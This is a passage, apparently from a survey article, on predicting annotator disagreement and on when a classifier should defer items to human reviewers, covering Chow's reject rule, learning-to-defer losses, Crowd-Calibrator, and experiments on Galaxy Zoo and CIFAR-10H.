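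Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found no clear advantage in predicting disagreement directly. One model predicted the variance of the ratings, while others predicted the share of people who would choose each rating, from which the researchers calculated the variance. They used three datasets in which people rated how offensive, hateful or toxic a text was, on scales of three or five points.

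The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.39 for both methods on offensive language and 0.31 for both on toxicity. On hate speech, it was 0.42 for the direct model and 0.45 for the distribution model. The distribution results are the best for each dataset among four ways of training on distributions. The direct model had a slightly smaller average error on two of the datasets, but a router that defers the most disputed items uses only their ranking.

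This result is consistent with the theorem because the annotators and models worked from the same text, whereas the models in the retinal study lacked some case information. Zhang and Çöltekin also trained their direct model on exact scores, a method that had worked poorly for Raghu and colleagues. Direct prediction therefore seems most promising when reviewers will have records that the model lacks. If both have the same information, a soft-label classifier is at least as good a choice, and it also predicts which classes people are likely to choose. Language models can also predict where experts will disagree, as a later section explains.

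Both methods had trouble with texts that split people into opposite camps. Zhang and Çöltekin measure this with an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here low, middle and high are the shares of ratings in each part of the scale. In one example, a comment criticises men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three annotators found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because the comment repeats the insults, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. For texts with an index near 1, the distribution models predicted only about 0.4.

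Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because, with about five ratings per text, some perfect splits happen by chance, and even an ideal model would predict less opposition for those texts than the ratings show. But the models also had few extreme examples to learn from, and it may not be possible to tell from the text which annotators' beliefs will clash. A moderation system that sends to human review only comments with very high predicted opposition could therefore miss many of the comments that divide people most.

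### When each case has only one judgement

Many organisations have years of expert decisions but only one per case, so they cannot compare experts' decisions on the same case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to find cases on which experts would probably agree, and applies it to a child-abuse hotline, where a call worker decides whether a social worker should investigate a report.

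One method first trains a model to predict the call worker's decision from the information on file. Suppose the model is well calibrated and predicts an investigation with at least 95% probability for a group of calls. Then call workers ordered an investigation in at least 95% of those calls. If calls were assigned to workers at random, different workers must have almost always made the same decision on calls in this group.

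A prediction of 50% does not necessarily mean that workers disagree, because the model may be poor or lack information that would make the decision obvious. In the number example, a classifier without the sign predicts 0.5 even when nearly all annotators agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore identify only consistent cases and draw no conclusion about the rest, so their method can't produce a list of contested items for a router.

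Workers don't take calls at random, however. If one person handles most night calls and always orders an investigation, the model will predict those decisions confidently, although the other workers might have decided differently. To detect this, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more in training:

influence of worker h = (1/nₕ) × dP/dε

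Here P is the predicted probability, ε is the extra weight on each of the worker's cases, and nₕ is the number of those cases. An approximation gives this value without retraining the model for every worker.

A confident prediction counts as evidence of agreement if the influence on it is spread over many workers and nearly all of that influence favours the predicted decision. It also counts if no worker has any noticeable influence, because the prediction would then stay the same whichever workers were given more weight. The prediction for the night calls would meet neither condition if it depended mainly on that one worker.

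De-Arteaga and colleagues use the agreed decisions to correct the training labels for a risk model. The hotline's existing model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, an outcome that doesn't cover the many at-risk children who get other help and stay with their families. The corrected labels use the workers' decision where workers appear to agree and the recorded outcome everywhere else. A developer can also replace labels in one direction only, for example by using agreed decisions to investigate a call but not agreed decisions to dismiss one.

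The workers' decisions also provide information where outcomes are missing. What happened to a child is known only if someone investigated, so types of calls that workers always dismiss have no recorded outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the combined labels significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the removal outcome doesn't capture.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' approach assumes that experts who agree are usually right, but experts can share a prejudice or a mistaken belief. The recorded outcomes can't rule this out because their own accuracy is in doubt. The researchers suggest comparing the agreed decisions across demographic groups, which can reveal signs of a shared error but can't establish whether there is one. The new labels improve the model only if, in cases where experts agree, the experts' decisions match the real aim more often than the recorded outcomes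 do.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also propose a system that defers cases to people when experts appear to agree and has the model make recommendations on the rest, which is the opposite of deferring contested items. A single reviewer's decision is most predictable on the deferred cases, and they expect that a model imitating the experts on those cases would produce almost the same results. They leave these cases to people because a recommendation might only confirm what the expert already believes. Where expertise is scarce, they suggest using the imitating model instead, so that a hospital without specialists could benefit from decisions made at a leading one.

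## When does sending an item to a reviewer help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose sending reviewers the cases on which reviewers agree, which is the opposite of sending the cases on which they disagree. If the aim is to reduce errors, whether to send an item to a reviewer depends on how often the reviewer and the classifier would each be right about it, and on what the review costs.

### Chow's reject rule

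The oldest rule for handing over an item uses only the classifier's probabilities. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read characters, and assigned weights to errors, to rejected characters and to correct readings in order to find the best system overall. In the simplest version of what researchers now call *Chow's rule*, a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting the item costs c. If q is the classifier's highest class probability, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the system should reject the item when

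q ≤ 1 − c

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the classifier needs accurate probabilities only near the thresholds.

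The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the penalty for rejecting an item, c, must be higher than that for a correct answer and lower than that for a wrong one. If a wrong answer has a penalty of E instead of 1, the confidence threshold becomes 1 − c/E. With c = 0.2, raising E from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95.

Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this no longer holds when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Overconfident classifiers are a problem because a confidence threshold rejects almost none of their predictions.

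The rule also does not account for who decides the rejected item. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, describe the rule as the special case in which the next decision-maker is always right.

### Adding reviewer accuracy

Real reviewers make mistakes, and they make more of them on some items than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore replaced the fixed cost of rejection with the reviewer's own expected error. Let a be the reviewer accuracy on the item and c the cost of the review, with one error as the unit. Keeping the item has an expected cost of 1 − q, and deferring it has an expected cost of 1 − a + c. Deferral is cheaper when

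a − c > q

The system should defer when reviewer accuracy minus the cost of review exceeds the model's highest class probability. Mozannar and Sontag prove this rule without the cost term, and Jitkrittum and colleagues prove it with the term included. If the reviewer is always right, the rule reduces to Chow's.

Here q must be the true probability that the classifier's answer is right. The classifier's confidence can substitute for q only if the classifier is calibrated.

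Suppose there are four items and the review cost is 0.05, so twenty reviews count as much as one error. A reviewer is nearly always right about items A and B because people agree about them, but people disagree about C and D.

| Item | Model's highest probability | Reviewer accuracy | Accuracy minus cost | Deferral rule | Chow's rule | Defer contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
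| B | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Defer | Defer | Keep |
| C | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Keep | Keep | Defer |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Keep | Defer | Defer |

The deferral rule sends only B to a person. The reviewer is slightly better than the model on A, but an improvement of 0.01 is too small to justify the review. On D the model is unsure, but the reviewer would do even worse. A router that sends contested items to people defers C and D instead, so it agrees with the deferral rule only on A.

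With 100 items of each kind, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Errors plus review cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Deferral rule (B) | 100 | 49 | 54 |
| Chow's rule (B and D) | 200 | 54 | 64 |
| Defer contested items (C and D) | 200 | 133 | 143 |
| Defer everything | 400 | 95 | 115 |

Sending the contested items to reviewers produces more errors than leaving every item to the classifier. Most of the extra errors come from C, where reviewers overrule a classifier that is nearly always right.

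Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove that a wrong routing decision raises the expected loss by exactly the gap between the two sides of the rule. The increase is 0.04 for wrongly deferring A, 0.10 for wrongly deferring D, 0.32 for wrongly keeping B, and 0.47 for wrongly deferring C. A rough estimate of reviewer accuracy is therefore good enough for many items, as long as it isn't badly wrong on items like B and C.

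Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a limit on the share of deferred items is equivalent to some value of c. The system then defers the items with the largest difference between reviewer accuracy and q, starting with B (0.37).

Deferring the least confident items works just as well as the full rule if the reviewer is equally accurate on every item. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested what happens when the reviewer's accuracy varies, using a larger image network in place of a human. In one experiment, the larger network specialised in dogs and was trained on only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. It was much worse at classifying those other photographs, but a router that used only the smaller network's confidence kept sending them to it. When the larger network had been trained on all the photographs, also using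 its confidence added little.

In another experiment, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10. The low-confidence router wasted deferrals on these classes because the larger network could do no better on them. Random labels differ from human disagreement, but as with item D, the first decision-maker is unsure and the next one has no better answer.

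If several reviewers are available, the system should compare the model with the most accurate reviewer for the item. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves this for reviewers who charge nothing. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds fees for each reviewer and for extra information, which can make a less accurate reviewer the best choice. Suppose each option is scored by its accuracy minus its fees. A specialist who is right 90% of the time and costs 0.10 scores 0.80, while a general doctor who is right 80% of the time and costs 0.03 scores 0.77. If the patient's records cost 0.02 and raise the general doctor's accuracy to 95%, the general doctor with the records scores 0.90 and is the better choice.

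Reviewer accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* applies the same rule using the reviewer's current accuracy. If fatigue lowered a reviewer's accuracy on items like B from 0.97 to 0.60, deferring them would no longer be worth the cost.

### Reviewer accuracy and the label distribution

A developer can calculate reviewer accuracy from the label distribution by assuming that reviewers answer like the annotators. Let pᵢ be the share of annotators who would choose class i, and tᵢ the probability that class i counts as correct. If the reviewer's answer and the correct answer are independent once the item is fixed, then

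a = Σ pᵢtᵢ

The values of tᵢ depend on the kind of truth the developer has chosen. The table uses the formula to compare a reviewer with a classifier that answers "cat" for the blurry photograph, which has shares of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer.

| What counts as correct | Reviewer accuracy | Accuracy of the answer "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| An outside fact or adjudicated label, which is cat | 0.70 | 1 |
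| An outside fact or adjudicated label, which is dog | 0.20 | 0 |
| The annotators' majority vote | 0.70 | 1 |
| The answer of another random annotator | 0.54 | 0.70 |

If the animal is a dog, the classifier is wrong, so even a reviewer with a 20% chance of being right is better. But the router has no access to the true label, so its decision also has to account for the more likely case, in which the reviewer would overrule a correct answer.

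The last row is an example of a general result. A reviewer from the same pool as the annotators chooses class i with probability pᵢ, and another random annotator agrees with probability pᵢ, so the reviewer's accuracy is Σ pᵢ². A model that knows the label distribution always answers with the most popular class, so its accuracy is the largest share, p_max. No share is larger than p_max, and the shares add up to 1, so

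Σ pᵢ² ≤ Σ pᵢ × p_max = p_max

One reviewer from the same pool therefore can't improve on that model, even if the review is free. The two are equally accurate only when every class that anyone chose has the same share of the votes, as with a unanimous vote or an even split. With two classes, the model's accuracy exceeds the reviewer's by (2p_max − 1)(1 − p_max). The gap is largest when people split 75 to 25. The model is then right 75% of the time and the reviewer 62.5%.

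Inoshita cites earlier simulations in which agreement between annotators was not an upper limit on a model's performance. The inequality explains why, since two annotators agree at a rate of Σ pᵢ², and a model can exceed that rate by always giving the most common answer.

This standard of truth also affects how to read the four items. Suppose they have two classes. If a reviewer matches another annotator only 55% of the time on item C, then people split about 66 to 34, so no answer can be right 97% of the time and a classifier with a confidence of 0.97 would be overconfident. The description of C is possible only if the correct answer comes from something other than annotators' labels, such as a biopsy result that the classifier predicts better than people do. On item B, a reviewer accuracy of 0.97 means that about 98.5% of people would give the same answer. Deferring B helps because the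 classifier has not learned the answer that almost everyone gives.

The inequality holds for other kinds of truth too. If the model's input accounts for all of the connection between a reviewer's answer and the correct one, the reviewer's accuracy is an average of the tᵢ and can't exceed the largest of them. So a reviewer can be more accurate than a model only if the model makes poor use of its input or the reviewer knows something that the input doesn't contain.

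### When a reviewer can still do better

The clearest exception is when the reviewer has information the model lacks. In the earlier example of patients with identical retinal photographs but different histories, a model with only the photograph is right about half of them, while a doctor who knows the histories is right every time. Mozannar and Sontag mention privacy as one reason a model might not get such information. The router doesn't have it either, which makes it hard to predict when the reviewer's information will matter. The router has to learn this from past cases in which reviewers had the records.

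The annotators' votes don't measure the accuracy of a reviewer with greater expertise, because that reviewer comes from a different pool. For example, a birdwatcher can tell from a photograph whether a bird is a crow or a raven, but a classifier can't learn the difference from the crowd's split votes.

Using several reviewers reduces the effect of one unusual opinion. If people split 70 to 30 between two classes, a single reviewer matches another random annotator 58% of the time, and the majority of three reviewers does so 61% of the time. A model that estimates the split correctly and chooses the more common class does so 70% of the time. More votes from the same pool can raise the panel's rate to 70% but no higher, so a panel is useful mainly when the model's estimate of the split is wrong. Reviewers who discuss the item can do more, because one of them may point out evidence that the others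 missed.

### Should people decide contested items anyway?

Counting errors makes sense only if an item has a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "signal" for disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recognises that disagreement can be legitimate. When it is, it is reasonable to ask who should decide, as well as who would be more accurate.

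Suppose a platform receives 100 comments, and for each one 60% of people would delete it and 40% would leave it up. A model that follows the majority deletes all 100. If each comment instead goes to one randomly chosen person, about 40 stay up, so the minority's view affects some decisions. Random assignment resembles the probabilistic voting rules that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* discusses for combining annotators' labels, where the result can be a distribution instead of one winning label.

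But two identical comments would then get different decisions 48% of the time, depending only on who reviewed them. Someone whose comment was deleted could fairly object that a rule announced in advance and applied to everybody would be more legitimate. A single reviewer also doesn't represent the range of opinion any better than a majority label does.

Accountability is a better reason for human review. A reviewer can consider the context, explain the decision and change it after an appeal. This is useful even if the reviewer agrees with the public no more often than the classifier does. But the reviewer needs enough time and the authority to overrule the classifier. If a reviewer has ten seconds and must follow a fixed policy, the organisation has someone to blame, but the decision is no more carefully considered. The people who wrote the policy and set the thresholds are still responsible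 for most of the outcome.

The deferral rule can include a value for human judgement. Charusaie and colleagues allow an extra penalty for the classifier's decisions as well as for the reviewer's. If a developer gives every automatic decision on a contested item a penalty b, the rule becomes

a − c > q − b

Item D then goes to a person if b is above 0.10, and item C if b is above 0.47. Someone who wants a person to decide C is therefore willing to accept almost half an extra error for each item like it. That may be reasonable for a political comment on which no answer is really an error, but it is hard to defend for a tumour that a biopsy could identify.

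Unequal costs of error can also justify deferral. Suppose a comment has a 30% chance of being hateful, and a reviewer would be right 72% of the time whether or not it is hateful. If both kinds of error cost 1, the classifier's best choice is to leave the comment up, at an expected cost of 0.30. Deferring has an expected cost of 0.28 for errors plus 0.05 for the review, or 0.33, so the system should not defer. Now suppose that leaving up a hateful comment costs 5, while deleting an acceptable one still costs 1. The classifier's best choice is then to delete the comment, at an expected cost of 0.70. Deferring has an expected cost of 0.28 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) + 0.05 = 0.67, so the system should defer.

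A reviewer who has no information beyond the model's input doesn't help, even when some errors are worse than others. Such a reviewer in effect picks a decision at random, which on average can't do better than always choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. The reviewer in the example helps because their judgment has a 72% chance of being right on each kind of comment, which adds information.

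It is also hard to know what value to give correct, incorrect and rejected decisions. In *How do you feel?*, Casati (2023) asked 160 people to rate how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each kind of machine decision on hate speech, using a scale with no upper limit. Casati used the ratings to choose when to accept the model's decision, and to choose between models by the total value of their decisions instead of their accuracy. Users' opinions are a sensible source for these values, but the people most harmed by hateful comments may be a small share of any survey.

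Limited review capacity is probably the most practical objection to deferring contested items. In the four-item example, 100 reviews of B prevent 37 errors, while 100 reviews of C add 42 and 100 reviews of D add 5. If a platform fills its queue with comments that divide people, its reviewers have less time for comments that the classifier gets wrong but any person would get right.

### Crowd-Calibrator

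In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) built a system that abstains on (gives no answer for) subjective items. They first trained a language model on soft labels from two hate-speech datasets with one to five votes per text. The model was often still confident about texts that divided the annotators. The labels may be part of the reason, because the researchers computed them by applying a softmax to raw vote counts. This gives the leading class 0.73 both for a single vote and for a two-to-one split, so the model can't learn to tell these cases apart.

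Crowd-Calibrator therefore uses a separate component, the crowd estimator, to predict how people would vote on a text. The system's base model, a version of RoBERTa trained on majority labels, gives a probability for each class, and the system abstains if this distribution is far from the predicted votes. Most of the best versions add the base model's entropy to the distance, so that the system also abstains when the model and the crowd are both undecided.

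For hate speech, the researchers had no dataset with more than five votes per text, so they trained 24 small networks, each to imitate one person who had labelled more than 2,000 texts in other datasets. The system combines the networks' predictions into an estimated vote. For sentence pairs, they trained one small network on 2,490 pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes.

The score leads to different choices from the deferral rule. Suppose the four items have two classes, the model and the crowd favour the same class, and the reviewer's accuracy on each item equals the crowd's share for that class. One version of the score adds the entropy to the distance that Baan and colleagues used (half the sum of the absolute differences). The scores are then 1.04 for B, 0.72 for D, 0.55 for C and 0.14 for A. Crowd-Calibrator would abstain on B first, which matches the deferral rule, but then on D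 and C, which the deferral rule leaves with the model.

Abstaining on C makes more sense if the system has to report probabilities instead of a single class, because a confident prediction on an item that divides annotators is then inaccurate even if it names the most popular class. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that under cross-entropy loss, Chow's rule amounts to rejecting items on which the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies from item to item because the expected loss also includes the entropy of the true probabilities. Crowd-Calibrator's score is similar but uses the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities.

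Khurana and colleagues compared Crowd-Calibrator with a simple confidence threshold. The table gives the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is roughly the accuracy on answered items, averaged over all levels of coverage. The Crowd-Calibrator figures are for the best version on each test set.

| Test set | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as the training data | 0.930 | 0.929 |
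| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Sentence pairs, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Sentence pairs, ANLI | 0.281 | 0.335 |
| Sentence pairs, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

Predicting the crowd's votes helped most on HateCheck, followed by ANLI and ChaosNLI, but didn't help on hate speech that resembled the training data. On ChaosNLI, it let the model answer 36% of the pairs with 90% accuracy, compared with 8% using the confidence threshold. In one pair, the first sentence describes people socialising near bicycles, and the second describes people talking near parked motorcycles. The base model predicted that the second follows from the first, but the correct label was contradiction, and Crowd-Calibrator abstained.

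The reported gains are probably somewhat too large. The ChaosNLI test set has only 312 pairs, and choosing the best of several versions on the test set favours Crowd-Calibrator. For the three other hate-speech datasets, Khurana and colleagues also reported results for the group of imitated annotators that did best on each. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know in advance which group to use. On HateCheck, all three reported versions scored at least 0.687, so choosing the best one is unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

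The results also provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would help, because they cover only the items that the model answered. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining relies on a more accurate fallback. A single reviewer from the same crowd is not a more accurate fallback for items like C and D.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) predicts whether annotators will disagree about which values support an argument. It doesn't imitate particular people or groups, so nobody has to choose whose votes to imitate. But people agree about both item A and item B, so a router that predicts only disagreement can't identify which one needs a reviewer.

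## How are deferral systems trained, and how well do they work with real human labels?

To tell item A from item B, a router needs training data that include a reviewer's answer and the correct label for each past item. Researchers call training on such data *learning to defer*. The deferral rule compares the classifier's chance of being right with the reviewer's, but the data contain neither probability.

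### Why the rule needs a substitute loss

The natural aim is to minimise the system's errors, but the error count can't guide training. Training makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a raw score of 3.9 for cat and 4.0 for dog. Raising the cat score by 0.01 helps, but the classifier still answers dog, so the error count stays the same.

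Mozannar and Sontag therefore train with a *surrogate loss*, a substitute loss that changes smoothly with the raw scores. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it also leads to the decisions with the fewest expected errors.

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary classifier, train another model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this is consistent too, but object that the classifier can't adapt to the reviewer. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight line between two classes, and the items come from two groups. No line can separate the classes in the larger group, but the reviewer is always right about those items. A line can separate the classes for most of the smaller group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and probably fits neither. Training it together with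 the router allows it to fit the smaller group while the reviewer handles the larger one.

### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes. For ten kinds of object, the network produces eleven raw scores and converts them to eleven probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for an item with correct label y is

loss = −ln q(y) − [reviewer was right] × ln q(defer)

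The bracket is 1 if the reviewer gave the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the reviewer was wrong. When the reviewer was right, the loss also rewards a high probability for "defer", which leaves less probability for the correct class.

Let ηᵢ be the true probability that class i is correct, given the model's input, and a the reviewer accuracy. The loss is lowest on average when

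q(i) = ηᵢ / (1 + a) and q(defer) = a / (1 + a)

The ideal outputs for the classes and for "defer" have the same denominator, so "defer" has the highest probability exactly when a is greater than every ηᵢ. This is the deferral rule with free reviews. Suppose item B from the earlier example has two classes, with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and a reviewer accuracy of 0.97. The ideal outputs are 0.30 and 0.20 for the classes and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. Item D has the same class probabilities but a reviewer accuracy of 0.55. Its ideal outputs are 0.39 and 0.26 for the classes and 0.35 for "defer", so the classifier decides.

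The same formula gives an estimate of reviewer accuracy, q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). But a trained network's value for "defer" can exceed one half, which makes the estimate greater than 1, the highest possible accuracy. At 0.6, for example, the estimate would be 1.5. Verma and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2022, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. The flaw matters if a platform wants to rank items by how much a review would help, because that requires usable estimates as well as correct decisions.

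Mozannar and Sontag also offer a version of their loss that gives the correct-class term a weight α on items the reviewer got right. Setting α below 1 focuses the classifier's training on items the reviewer got wrong. Their proof of consistency covers only α = 1, so developers have to choose other values by experiment.

### How agreement among reviewers gets extra weight

With several reviewers, the direct extension adds one "defer" class for each of them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* calls the result additive cross-entropy, because the loss gains a term for every reviewer who was right:

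loss = −ln q(y) − Σ ln q(defer to j), summed over the reviewers j who were right

If six of eight reviewers are right about an item, the loss has seven terms instead of one, so the item has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training.

Human agreement affects training in this way even though the loss contains no measure of disagreement. Suppose a system has 20 reviewers who answer like the annotators. An item that everybody labels correctly has a weight of 21. The blurry cat, which 70% of people label correctly, has an average weight of 15, and an item that 20% label correctly has an average weight of 5. An item that every reviewer gets wrong has a weight of only 1, although only the classifier could get it right.

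In theory, these weights don't change which output is largest, because the ideal outputs are still ηᵢ and the reviewers' accuracies, all divided by the same number. But a real network can't reach the ideal output for every item, and the weights determine which items it fits best. Items that nearly all reviewers get right tend to be easy, while the close decisions between classifier and reviewer involve other items.

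The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated reviewers who were right at most about 70% of the time. A less accurate reviewer was never right when a more accurate one was wrong, so adding more of them should have changed nothing. With the additive loss, system accuracy fell from 81.5% with eight reviewers to 71.2% with 32, and coverage fell from 53% to 31%. A classifier alone was right about 91% of the time, so most of the deferrals lowered accuracy.

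One repair, which Liu and colleagues call PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right. That limits the weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other reviewers who were right. In a simulation with a generalist and a specialist, the system never chose the specialist on items that both could answer. Training could similarly lower a birdwatcher's score on easy photographs that many reviewers label correctly, and the router might then fail to send her a photograph of a raven.

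### Separate outputs for classes and reviewers

The one-vs-all method, also from Verma and colleagues, replaces the shared probabilities with separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this a cat?" and "Would reviewer 3 be right?" The output for each question has its own loss, so every estimate of reviewer accuracy is between 0 and 1, and one reviewer's success doesn't affect another's score.

But the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.6, while a reviewer has an estimated accuracy of 0.75. The system classifies the photograph itself because 0.8 is higher than 0.75. If the two class values were scaled to add up to 1, cat would get 0.57 and the system would defer to the reviewer.

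*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* proposes keeping ordinary probabilities for the classes and using yes-or-no outputs only for the reviewers. A network's final layers for a particular task are its *heads*, and here the classes share one head while each reviewer has another:

loss = −ln p(y) − (λ/J) Σ [tⱼ ln uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) ln(1 − uⱼ)]

J is the number of reviewers, tⱼ is 1 if reviewer j was right and 0 otherwise, uⱼ is the estimated accuracy of reviewer j on the item, and λ is the weight on the reviewers' part. The system defers if the highest uⱼ exceeds the highest class probability. Each training step changes a reviewer's raw score in proportion to tⱼ − uⱼ, regardless of the other reviewers' answers. If 55% of such reviewers are right about a certain kind of photograph, the estimates for that kind settle near 0.55, and the system leaves those photographs to any classifier that is right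 more often.

The researchers also prove a limit on how far the system can fall short of the best possible one:

extra errors ≤ C × √(extra loss), where C = max(2√2, √(2J/λ))

If λ grows in step with the number of reviewers, C stays the same as reviewers are added, while the corresponding constant for the additive loss, √(2(J + 1)), grows. In the test with redundant reviewers, the new method's accuracy stayed at about 92%, slightly above the classifier alone, while one-vs-all fell from 90.1% to 88.0%. The researchers tuned the reviewers' weight in the new method on the same images used to measure these accuracies, which gives that method a small advantage.

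The new loss is close to the simple approach that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. The class head learns from the correct labels alone, so it can't concentrate on the items reviewers get wrong. The heads affect each other only through the earlier layers, if training changes those layers. Whether the classifier needs to specialise in the items reviewers get wrong depends on how much it could learn without doing so.

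### Galaxy Zoo

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, an early study with human labels, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) measured the benefit of specialisation by comparing classifiers trained alone with classifiers trained together with a router. Their main dataset was Galaxy Zoo, with 10,000 galaxies for training and 4,000 for testing, in five classes. They used a single volunteer's label as the reviewer's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct answer.

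In one of their methods, the router gives each galaxy a number r between 0 and 1 during training, and the loss applies to a blend of the two answers:

blend = r × volunteer's answer + (1 − r) × classifier's prediction

The loss also includes r times the penalty for asking. When r is near 1, the classifier's prediction hardly affects the loss, so training improves the classifier mainly on galaxies that the router leaves to it. Another method estimates how much a volunteer's answer would improve the decision and compares that improvement with the penalty for asking.

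For the second method, the table shows the reduction in total loss from training the parts together, over a range of penalties for asking a human. Total loss is the errors plus that penalty.

| Classifier | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Two layers, 100 units | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |

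Joint training helped most when the classifier was too simple to learn the whole task, as in Mozannar and Sontag's straight-line example. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and they used ready-made measurements of each galaxy instead of images. Joint training would probably help a modern image network less, so separate heads are a reasonable choice for that kind of network.

Asking a volunteer about every galaxy had more than twice the loss of any other method, partly because the experiment treated the consensus as the correct answer. A volunteer could therefore help only where the classifier had failed to learn what most people see.

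Wilder and colleagues also tested joint training on 127 slides of lymph nodes. The reviewers were pathologists working under time pressure, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers. Over 68% of the reviewers' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. In that group, joint training reduced the classifier's error rate from 29% to zero. The classifier made more errors on slides that the pathologists nearly always got right, and total loss fell by about 2%. The group has only about 13 slides, so the result illustrates specialisation but doesn't measure it reliably.

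### CIFAR-10H

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* also reports results with CIFAR-10H annotators as reviewers. The researchers trained an image network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then froze every layer except the last, which they trained with each loss on 6,000 of the CIFAR-10H images. They used another 2,000 to choose settings and 2,000 for testing, and repeated this with five random selections of annotators. The table gives the results for 20 annotators. The last column counts each review as 0.05 of an error, as in the four-item example.

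| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Errors plus review cost, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 0.961 | 0.530 | 125 |
| One-vs-all | 0.956 | 0.335 | 155 |
| Additive loss | 0.951 | 0.183 | 180 |
| Deferring everything | 0.948 | 0 | 204 |
| Classifier alone | 0.888 | 1 | 224 |

The accuracy gap between separate heads and one-vs-all is ten images in 2,000, or 0.005. This is about as large as the variation between selections of annotators, which had standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.006. With five annotators, the gap was 0.001. The difference in coverage is much clearer, since separate heads used about 940 reviews and one-vs-all used 1,330. But training did not penalize reviews, and one-vs-all might have deferred less if it had.

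Every method, including deferring every image, beat the classifier alone because this classifier was weaker than the annotators. The larger MobileNetV3 that Singh and Pakrashi tested classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10H images correctly on its own, about the same accuracy as deferring every image here. A system built around that network would leave reviewers far fewer errors to correct.

About 98% of the reviewers' answers used for training and testing in this experiment were also not real, because each annotator labelled only 2% of the images. The researchers filled the gaps with what they describe as a smoothed class-prior prediction. Answers based only on how common each class is would be right about 10% of the time, but deferring every image gave 95% accuracy, so the filled-in answers must have used the correct label or other people's votes. They may match an annotator's average accuracy, but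 they can't show which images that person would have found hard.

The 0.961 figure is good evidence that the loss trains stably with many reviewers of roughly human accuracy, but weak evidence that a router can learn the strengths of 20 actual people, who each gave about 40 real answers on the test images.

### Reviewers made from votes

A more common way to handle missing answers is to simulate a reviewer from the label distribution. For each image, a program draws one vote at random and treats it as the reviewer's answer. This gives the right average accuracy for each item, so it fairly tests whether deferring to a randomly chosen person would help.

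Simulating a reviewer by sampling from human votes can't test whether the router sends items to the right person. Suppose 100 photographs all show ravens, and for each one 70% of people say raven and 30% say crow. Everyone might be unsure and right 70% of the time, or 70% of people might know ravens and always be right while the others are always wrong. The simulated reviewer is right 70% of the time in both cases. In the second case, a system that sends items to the real people could be right every time once it had learned whom to ask.

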